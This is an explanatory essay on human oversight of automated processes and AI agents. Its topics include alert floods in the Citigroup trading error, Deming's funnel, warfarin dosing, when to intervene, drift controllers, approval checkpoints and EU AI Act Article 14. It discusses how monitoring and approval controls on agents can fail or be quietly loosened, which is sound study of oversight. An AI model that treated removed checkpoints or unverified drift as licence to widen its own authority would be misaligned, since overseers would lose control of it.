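More warnings do not necessarily help people notice a fault. The Citigroup trader who created a $444 billion order in May 2022 received 711 warnings. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. The trader then checked one figure that should have shown the order's value. Because a price feed was down, the software used a price of −1 and showed −58 million, which looked like the expected amount.

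All 711 warnings then appeared in one pop-up window with 18 lines visible. Reading them would have taken about 40 screens, but the trader could use one click to override all the warnings that could be overridden. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list. It showed no amount, only a message that market data were missing. A last window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

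The people monitoring the trades did no better. The team responsible was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. As European share prices fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

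The trader found the error while checking a junior colleague's entry on a different screen, which showed the desk's total exposure to the market. The exposure should have been about $1.1 billion, but it was negative $800 million and falling fast. By then the order had been running for almost 14 minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Citigroup had a smaller version of the problem in 2018. Its monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence and found one rejected order too late, at a cost of $2.7 million.

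The 2022 error was quick, and a person made it, so it is weak evidence of how well people watch a process for months. Regulators also write notices about failures, not about the days when a warning worked. But an overseer of thousands of pumps or prices can easily receive a list of alerts like the trader's. The case suggests ranking alerts by possible harm and showing the total beside the value the overseer expects. Displaying a total is not always enough, since the trader approved one of $196 billion.

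### Deming's funnel

Noticing every deviation can also do harm if it leads people to correct each one. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel. Someone drops marbles through it at a target, and each lands a little off at random. The funnel is aimed correctly, so the best policy is to leave it alone. Moving it after every drop to offset the last miss in full makes the marbles land farther from the target on average.

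If *e(t)* is the random error of drop *t*, the funnel's new position is −*e(t)*, and the next marble lands at

x(t+1) = e(t+1) − e(t)

The two errors are independent and have the same variance σ², so the variance of the result is 2σ². The corrections have doubled it. Here are six drops, in millimetres from the target:

| Drop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel left alone | 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
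| Last miss offset in full | 3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 3 | −5 |

The average squared miss is 4.7 in the first row and 9.5 in the second. Smaller corrections add less variance. If the person offsets a fraction β of each miss, the variance is 2/(2 − β) times σ², an increase of only 11% when β is 0.2. Delay makes the scatter worse. A person who always offsets the miss before last in full is exactly at the stability limit for a delay of one step, and the marbles scatter ever more widely.

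Leaving the funnel alone is a mistake if it really is off target. A lasting offset of size *b* adds *b*² to the average squared miss, and full correction after every drop adds σ², so constant correction helps only if the offset is larger than one standard deviation (σ). It is better to watch several drops first, because averaging four misses and then moving the funnel once adds only σ²/4.

### Warfarin doses

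Doctors face this choice with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding. They set the dose using a blood test called the INR, which is higher when blood takes longer to clot. The usual target range is 2.0 to 3.0. A new dose takes days to have its full effect, and diet, illness and missed pills also affect the result.

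Rose, Ozonoff and colleagues (2009), in *Warfarin dose management affects INR control*, studied 3,961 patients at 94 community clinics for an average of 15 months. They modeled when clinicians typically changed the dose, then compared each patient's actual number of changes with the number the model predicted. Patients close to the prediction spent 70.1% of the time in the target INR range, compared with 65.8% for those with fewer changes and 62.0% for those with more.

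On average, the clinicians changed the dose when the INR was 1.8 or lower, or 3.2 or higher. In the researchers' simulations, the best thresholds were 1.7 and 3.3. Using those would have raised time in range from 68% to 74%, or about 22 more days a year. That gain is large for such a small shift, and some of it may come from applying any threshold consistently, because these clinicians did not routinely use dosing algorithms, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

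The study can't show that extra dose changes caused the poorer control. A patient who often forgets pills has unstable readings and so gets more dose changes. In *Defining time in therapeutic range for busy clinicians*, Vijenthira, Le Gal and colleagues (2014) propose frequent dose changes as a marker of patients who are doing badly on warfarin. The model could adjust for recorded conditions but not for causes missing from the records, and Rose and colleagues called for a randomised trial.

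A later study, *Management strategies following slightly out-of-range INRs* (Remer, Gu and colleagues, 2022), examined what happened after 45,351 readings that were up to 0.5 outside the target range. Clinicians changed the dose after 61% of them. The next reading was back in range 60.0% of the time after a dose change and 58.9% of the time without one. Patients also swung to the opposite side of the range slightly more often after a change, in roughly 10% of cases against 8%. For readings that were slightly high, changing the dose helped a little, with 61.8% back in range against 58.2%.

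Schulman, Melinyshyn and colleagues (2010) likewise found that a one-off dose correction in stable patients made little or no difference after two weeks compared with leaving the dose unchanged.

Most small deviations disappeared without help, as expected from the funnel experiment, but the variance came nowhere near doubling when clinicians did respond. Their corrections were presumably partial, and some of the deviations were real. Remer and colleagues did not randomise the decisions or measure bleeding or clots. Their result supports waiting after a small, unexplained deviation in a stable patient, but not when readings are far out of range or keep moving in the same direction.

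### Context that sensors don't measure

Remer and colleagues excluded readings with a known cause, such as illness or a change of diet, but these are the cases where a person can add most. A clinician who learns that a patient has just started a new medicine has a reason to act that isn't in the INR readings. Similarly, a pump wearer knows about a run planned for the afternoon, and a hotel manager knows that a conference has moved to another city.

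People also catch errors that agents miss in each other's work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The lead agent caught 41% to 48% of the corrected errors, many of them its own. Among errors missed by whoever made them, the person often caught about as many as the lead agent. The person rarely made the repair, with one exception involving the link between the agents and the X-ray equipment. These counts exclude errors that nobody caught.

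Wang and colleagues analysed failed agent runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. A separate reader, not necessarily a person, might have used it. But the sample excludes successful runs, in which agents may have used such evidence well.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that different models and fixed software checks can supply much of the independent judgement that people usually provide. In a 2025 competition that barred human help, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws. Ghanem would leave people three tasks: deciding what the system should achieve, answering for the results, and stopping it as a last resort. Ghanem writes about software security, but deciding what the system should achieve matters just as much in pricing, where an agent can meet its profit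 goal while leaving customers worse off.

Ghanem also points out that a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the agent adds little. If an agent is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses 10% of those errors, 1% of cases go wrong unnoticed, provided the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the reviewer may miss nearly every error it causes. Reviewers also lose some independence if they read the agent's conclusion before forming their own view.

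### What helps overseers

The best-supported aid is quickly telling people how their earlier decisions turned out, though the evidence is one experiment with short tasks. Simple rules also look useful. Cardiovascular Business' *Struggling with warfarin?* reports that, in a large drug trial, clinics that followed a basic dosing rule had better INR control. The rule may not be the cause, because well-run clinics may be better both at following rules and at other parts of care. Trial patients are also not typical, so the result may not apply to other patients.

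Mitchell and colleagues list many other measures, including breaks, rotating staff, regular practice without the agent, and asking overseers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Most of the support for these measures comes from other kinds of automation or from reasoning about attention, and the paper does not test them on agents. Users may dislike designs that force them to think harder.

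Recognizing that a supervisor has too much work is easier than deciding how much to assign. The Citigroup desk that missed 284 alerts was covering for another team and answering clients' questions about the falling market. Employers can set aside uninterrupted time to review a slow process, which a trading desk often can't do, but none of these studies shows how many agents one person can oversee well.

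Mitchell and colleagues suggest that managers could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. In the coding experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the defect. Eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable indicators. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also inflate their recorded times by leaving the window open.

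Planted errors could partly make up for slow feedback. An overseer reviews recorded cases, some with known faults, and learns which were faulty the same day instead of months later. The cases should also include ordinary fluctuations that need no response. Otherwise, the overseer learns to intervene whenever something looks unusual, which can make results worse. In Deming's funnel experiment, adjusting the funnel after every drop left the marbles further from the target.

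## When a person should intervene

An overseer who corrects every deviation makes a stable process worse, but waiting for certainty may let a harmful setting run for months. The decision depends on the downsides of waiting and of intervening, and an overseer can estimate both at least roughly.

Suppose a firm sells monthly subscriptions to an online service, and its pricing agent raises the fee for new customers by 0.5% a day. Each customer keeps the fee they joined at, and the firm learns 30 days later whether they renew.

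### What each intervention leaves running

The overseer has five options:

| Intervention | What the overseer does | What continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the limits | Allows smaller steps or a smaller total | The agent may keep raising the fee, only more slowly |
| Hold the setting | Freezes the fee at today's level | New customers pay today's fee, which may already be too high |
| Return to an earlier setting | Restores an earlier fee | Customers who joined at higher fees have yet to decide whether to renew |
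| Switch to the fallback mode | Lets a simpler rule set the fee, such as a fixed price list | The same decisions are pending, and the rule may ignore them |
| Replace the agent | Installs a different program or version | The new agent inherits the fee and the pending decisions |

None of these removes pending effects. If the firm restores the original fee on day 42, customers who joined in the previous 30 days are still paying 7% to 23% more than the original fee. Poor renewal figures may therefore keep arriving for a month after the fix. An overseer who blames the restored fee will cut it again, which is the mistake the water-tank program made. Similarly, insulin already delivered keeps acting after a pump suspends delivery, and a trading firm still holds the shares it bought before it used a kill function.

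Reverting also requires a suitable earlier setting. The safest choice is the latest fee whose results the firm has seen, which is at least 30 days old. Nobody knows yet whether last week's fee worked, even though it is closer to today's. A fallback mode or a new agent needs the ledger of pending effects, or it may repeat corrections that the old agent has just made.

Replacing the agent helps only if the agent is at fault. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), points out that some failures arise between the agents of different organisations, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. For example, a hotel can replace its own pricing agent but not a neighbouring hotel's.

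### How far a setting can move unseen

For the subscription fee, suppose the unverified period is 42 days: 30 for the renewals, 10 for a detector to tell a real change from chance, and 2 for the firm to respond. If every step goes up, the fee rises in that time by

1.005^42 − 1 = 23%

If the agent raised and lowered the fee at random, the fee would typically move only about 3% over 42 days (0.5% × √42). An overseer who has seen only small, harmless movements for months could therefore badly underestimate how far the agent can move the fee in one direction.

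If the firm will accept an unverified change of at most 5%, it can limit each step to 1.05^(1/42) − 1, or about 0.12%. Or it can keep the 0.5% steps and make the agent pause after nine of them, when the fee is up 4.6%. A tenth step would take the increase to 5.1%. The pause suits a firm that needs a higher fee, because the fee reaches that level in nine days. But if the increase is a mistake, more customers pay nearly all of it, and the total overcharge over the 42 days is about 60% larger than with the smaller steps.

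Small steps have a different weakness because their effects are harder to detect. The CUSUM detector described earlier needed about 10 observations to catch a shift of one standard deviation and 38 to catch a shift half that size. If smaller steps halve the effect on renewals, the unverified period grows from 42 days to 70, and steps of 0.12% then add up to about 8.5%. A cap on the total change is safer than small steps because it still holds when the overseer has misjudged the delay.

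The firm has to measure the total increase from a fee whose results it knows, and allow further increases only as results for the earlier ones come in. If it allows another 5% every month regardless, the fee can rise by about 80% in a year.

### Weighing the cost of waiting

Let *p* be the probability that the current setting is harmful, *L* the loss per step if it is, *w* the number of steps until useful evidence arrives, and *c* the cost of intervening. Waiting for the evidence costs *p* × *L* × *w* on average, so the overseer should intervene now if

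p × L × w > c

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fee is driving customers away, and the firm will find out in 30 days. If the fee is driving them away, the firm loses $2,000 a day. Going back to the old fee would cost $4,000 in staff time and lost revenue. The expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × 2,000 × 30, or $6,000, so the firm should intervene. If the firm can find out in 10 days from a good proxy, such as how often new customers use the service, the expected cost of waiting is only $2,000, and the firm should wait.

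The rule rests on several assumptions:

- The loss stays the same at every step, and intervening prevents all further loss. Pending losses are the same either way, so they don't count.
- The evidence settles the question when it arrives.
- Intervening costs *c* whether or not the setting is harmful.
- The overseer cares only about the average loss. Someone facing a small chance of bankruptcy or a dangerous low in blood sugar should act sooner than the rule suggests.

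The assumption of a constant loss matters most, because it fails if the agent keeps changing the fee. If the daily loss starts at $2,000 and grows by $2,000 every day, the firm loses $110,000 over ten days, and a 10% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $11,000. The firm should then intervene even though it has the proxy. Holding the fee would keep the daily loss at $2,000 and cut the expected cost of waiting to $2,000. Holding is often a good first response because it costs little and stops the problem from growing.

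Suppose the proxy detects only some harmful fees after 10 days, and the firm discovers the rest after 30. If the loss is again constant, waiting is still the better choice as long as the proxy detects more than half of the harmful fees.

The cost assumption sets the bar for intervening slightly too high. If the fee is harmful, a firm that waits will have to pay for the intervention later anyway, so the money is wasted only if the fee turns out to be fine. The condition then becomes *p* × *L* × *w* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which lowers the bar in the example from $4,000 to $3,600.

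The probability, *p*, is usually the least reliable estimate in the rule. In the example, the firm should intervene if *p* is above 6.7%, but few managers could say whether their suspicion amounts to 5% or 10%. With a delay of a year, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and almost any doubt would justify intervening. At that point, the rule is mainly a reason to find a measure that gives results sooner or to reduce the possible loss per step.

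### Acting only outside a band

Some processes drift all the time, so the overseer must repeatedly decide whether to adjust them. In the 1960s, the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed a policy for such processes, now called *bounded adjustment*. The operator forecasts the next deviation from the target and intervenes only when the forecast falls outside a set band, then corrects the full forecast deviation. *Multivariate bounded process adjustment schemes* attributes the band to the fixed cost of each adjustment, which makes it worthwhile to let the process drift for a while.

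For example, suppose a machine drifts by one unit a day, up or down at random. Being off target costs the square of the deviation in dollars each day, so a deviation of three units costs $9 a day. Each adjustment costs $216.

| Band | Average days between adjustments | Cost of being off target, per day | Cost of adjusting, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 unit | 1 | $0 | $216 | $216 |
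| ±3 units | 9 | $1.30 | $24 | $25.30 |
| ±6 units | 36 | $5.80 | $6 | $11.80 |
| ±12 units | 144 | $23.80 | $1.50 | $25.30 |

A random walk takes on average B² days to move B units from its starting point, and the average squared deviation along the way is about B²/6. The total cost is therefore lowest when B⁴ is six times the cost of an adjustment, which gives 6 units here. A rough estimate of the adjustment cost is good enough because, with the fourth power, doubling that cost would make the best band only 19% wider.

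If each correction takes ten days to work, the machine keeps drifting during that time, which adds about $10 a day to the cost of every band. The best width stays the same, but the operator has to include pending corrections in the forecast.

Bounded adjustment suits a process that drifts. In Deming's funnel experiment, the aim was already right, so no band would have been too wide. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, show with simple examples that the best scheme depends on the kind of disturbance, how the process responds to corrections, and the costs involved. When an operator can't estimate the costs, *Choice of Repeated and Bounded* suggests comparing schemes by how far off target they leave the process, how often they need a measurement, and how long they go between adjustments.

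The method also needs a known target. Nobody knows the right subscription fee in advance, so the firm can only set a band around the last fee whose results it has seen.

### Five points for a decision

The best time for a person to intervene is before launch, when no adjustments are awaiting feedback and limits are easy to change. The overseer can cap how much the agent may change before the effects are verified, decide who may stop it, and choose the setting or fallback mode that will then take over. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had to improvise while losses grew. But the overseer knows least before launch, so some of the limits will be wrong.

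An agent staying at a limit for a long time is a useful warning because people can see it before outcomes are known. An agent that keeps a fee at its cap may be right that customers would accept a higher one, or it may have misread its data. Finding out requires a measurement from outside the control loop, as it does when an insulin pump is stuck at maximum delivery. Raising the cap just to clear the warning would remove the protection when it may be needed most.

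A drift alarm raises *p*, though often by less than people expect. In the earlier example of 10,000 pumps, only about one alarm in five was genuine. At a *p* of 0.2, the expected cost of waiting 30 days would be $12,000, which would justify returning to the old subscription fee but not replacing the agent if that cost $50,000. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, so a cheap, reversible response makes more sense until someone finds it.

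Reviews should be timed by the outcome delay instead of the calendar. On day 20 of the subscription example, there is no renewal data yet, so any approval would rest on proxies. On day 42, the firm has results for the first 12 daily changes but not for the latest 30. Even if all 12 turned out well, up to 22% of the agent's changes could be harmful, because a run of 12 good results would still have at least a 5% chance of happening. To lower that limit from 22% to below 5%, the firm needs 59 good results in a row, which it can't have before day 89. This calculation assumes that the changes are independent. They aren't if the agent always moves the same way, so the real evidence is weaker.

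A person should always decide whether to widen the agent's authority, because its record under the old limits is weak evidence of what it would do with more room. If harm grows with the square of the error, doubling the cap quadruples the worst case. The overseer can widen one limit at a time, for a random subset of customers, and wait a full unverified period before going further. Authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Reid and colleagues note that the software around a language model may contain approval checkpoints, which determine how much the agent can do alone. An engineer who removes one to save time therefore widens the agent's authority.

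### A program that chooses the response

Most drift detectors raise an alarm and leave the response to somebody else. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, built a program that also chooses what to do, for models that sort cases into categories. It works in four steps:

1. It compares recent inputs and the model's confidence with a reference period, and estimates how likely each kind of drift is.
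2. It picks recent cases at random, obtains the correct answers, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate. The bound is the error rate in the sample plus a margin for chance.
3. If the bound is at most 20%, it chooses a cheap response, such as recalibrating the model's confidence, adapting the model slightly or requesting more answers. It can also do nothing.
4. If the bound is above 20%, it passes cases to a fallback such as human review, and schedules a return to an earlier version or a retraining.

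The program must wait 400 steps between returns to an earlier version and 800 steps between retrainings. Lamaakal and colleagues introduce these waits to reflect practical limits, such as the time needed to retrain and approve a model. The waits also give results time to arrive, since correct answers take 50 steps in the main tests.

With at least 95% probability, the program's bound is never below the true error rate of the period it covers, at any point in the run. This guarantee requires random sampling, so a firm that checked only the cases customers complained about would lose it.

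The guarantee also doesn't cover the newest decisions, because the program samples from 1,024 cases, the latest of which is 50 steps old. If the error rate jumped from 10% to 50%, the average over those cases would pass 20% only after they included 256 decisions made at the higher rate, about 300 steps after the jump. The safety margin could trigger the fallback earlier, but that isn't guaranteed.

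Lamaakal and colleagues tested the program on three streams of images and counted the steps on which the error rate exceeded 20%.

| Method | Tissue images from several hospitals | Photos and drawings | Artificially altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| The program without the bound | 7 | 11 | 8 |
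| The full program | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Constant adaptation performed nearly as well as the full program, but when nothing was wrong, it intervened on 80% to 85% of steps, compared with 9% to 13% for the full program. When answers arrived after 100 steps instead of 50, the full program took 78 steps to recover on the hospital images, up from 62.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the method as described. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate is back below 20%, so a run whose error rate never went above 20% should have a recovery time of zero, not 62. The program also requests at most 64 answers at a time, which gives a margin of at least 0.30 by the paper's formula. Even a sample with no errors would then keep the bound above 20%, and the program would never leave its fallback. The tests must have used different definitions or settings from those in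 the paper, so they are weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

The design is still instructive because it allows normal operation only when there is recent evidence of safety, rather than whenever no alarm has gone off. It would need changes for dosing or pricing. An image's correct label doesn't depend on earlier images, but the result of an insulin dose depends on the doses before it. A classifier can also decline a difficult case, while a pump always has to choose a dose, because delivering no insulin is a dose of zero.

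### Approval or automatic limits

A person who approves each step can prevent harm instead of just limiting it, and may know things that aren't in the agent's data. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. Requiring approval gives people that opportunity at every step.

Requiring a person to approve each small adjustment helps little, because no single step looks wrong. Approval also adds delay. If it increases the delay from one step to two, it makes a simple feedback loop with a gain of 0.8 unstable.

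The amount of work is another obstacle. Foster treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention. Suppose a shop sells 200 products, and an agent moves each price up or down by 0.5% a day. At one minute per change, approving them all takes more than three hours a day. The shop's manager could instead review a product only when its price has moved 5% since the last review. If the movements are random, each product comes up about once every 100 days, so the manager reviews about two a day. A price that rises every day comes up after ten days. These reviews include the cases most likely to matter.

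Automatic limits apply to every step and, unlike human reviewers, aren't affected by fatigue. But somebody has to choose them in advance, and they stay the same when circumstances change. They also permit any harm that falls within them. For example, two hotels' agents might settle on high prices without ever reaching a limit.

Tucker, Faltin and Doganaksoy describe a General Electric polymer plant where feedback software made the predictable corrections to the polymer's viscosity, while separate monitoring of the whole system was used to find unexpected causes of variation to remove. A chemical process is much better understood than a market, so the example shows only that this division of labour can work where engineers know the process well.

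For most series of small adjustments, automatic limits and reviews scheduled for when the outcomes are known work better than approving each change in advance. Advance approval makes sense for the rare step that is large or hard to undo, and for any increase in the agent's authority. The case for it is also stronger when adjustments are infrequent. If an agent changes a dose once a month, a doctor can check the result of the last change before approving the next.

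### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

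- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state"

The last requirement matters for a system such as an insulin pump, where a safe state has to include some way of getting insulin. Being able to reverse an output is less useful there.

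Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Its closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also sets no limit on how far a setting may move before its results are known. Even if a provider offered a stop button and clear instructions, the setting could still move 23% in 42 days. Other parts of the Act, such as its rules on risk management, may require more. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one expert warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

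These duties do not apply yet. The original date for many high-risk systems was August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applications, marking exams or assessing loans | 2 December 2027 |
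| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An insulin pump whose algorithm counts as AI would generally fall under the later date. Trading and the ordinary pricing of goods or hotel rooms are not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 will not cover most of the pricing and trading agents described earlier. The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, so software that only optimises a machine's performance no longer counts as one. This probably excludes many agents that make small adjustments in factories.

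Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption has no rule for adding up small updates, so it is unclear whether a system that changes a little every month would ever lose it.
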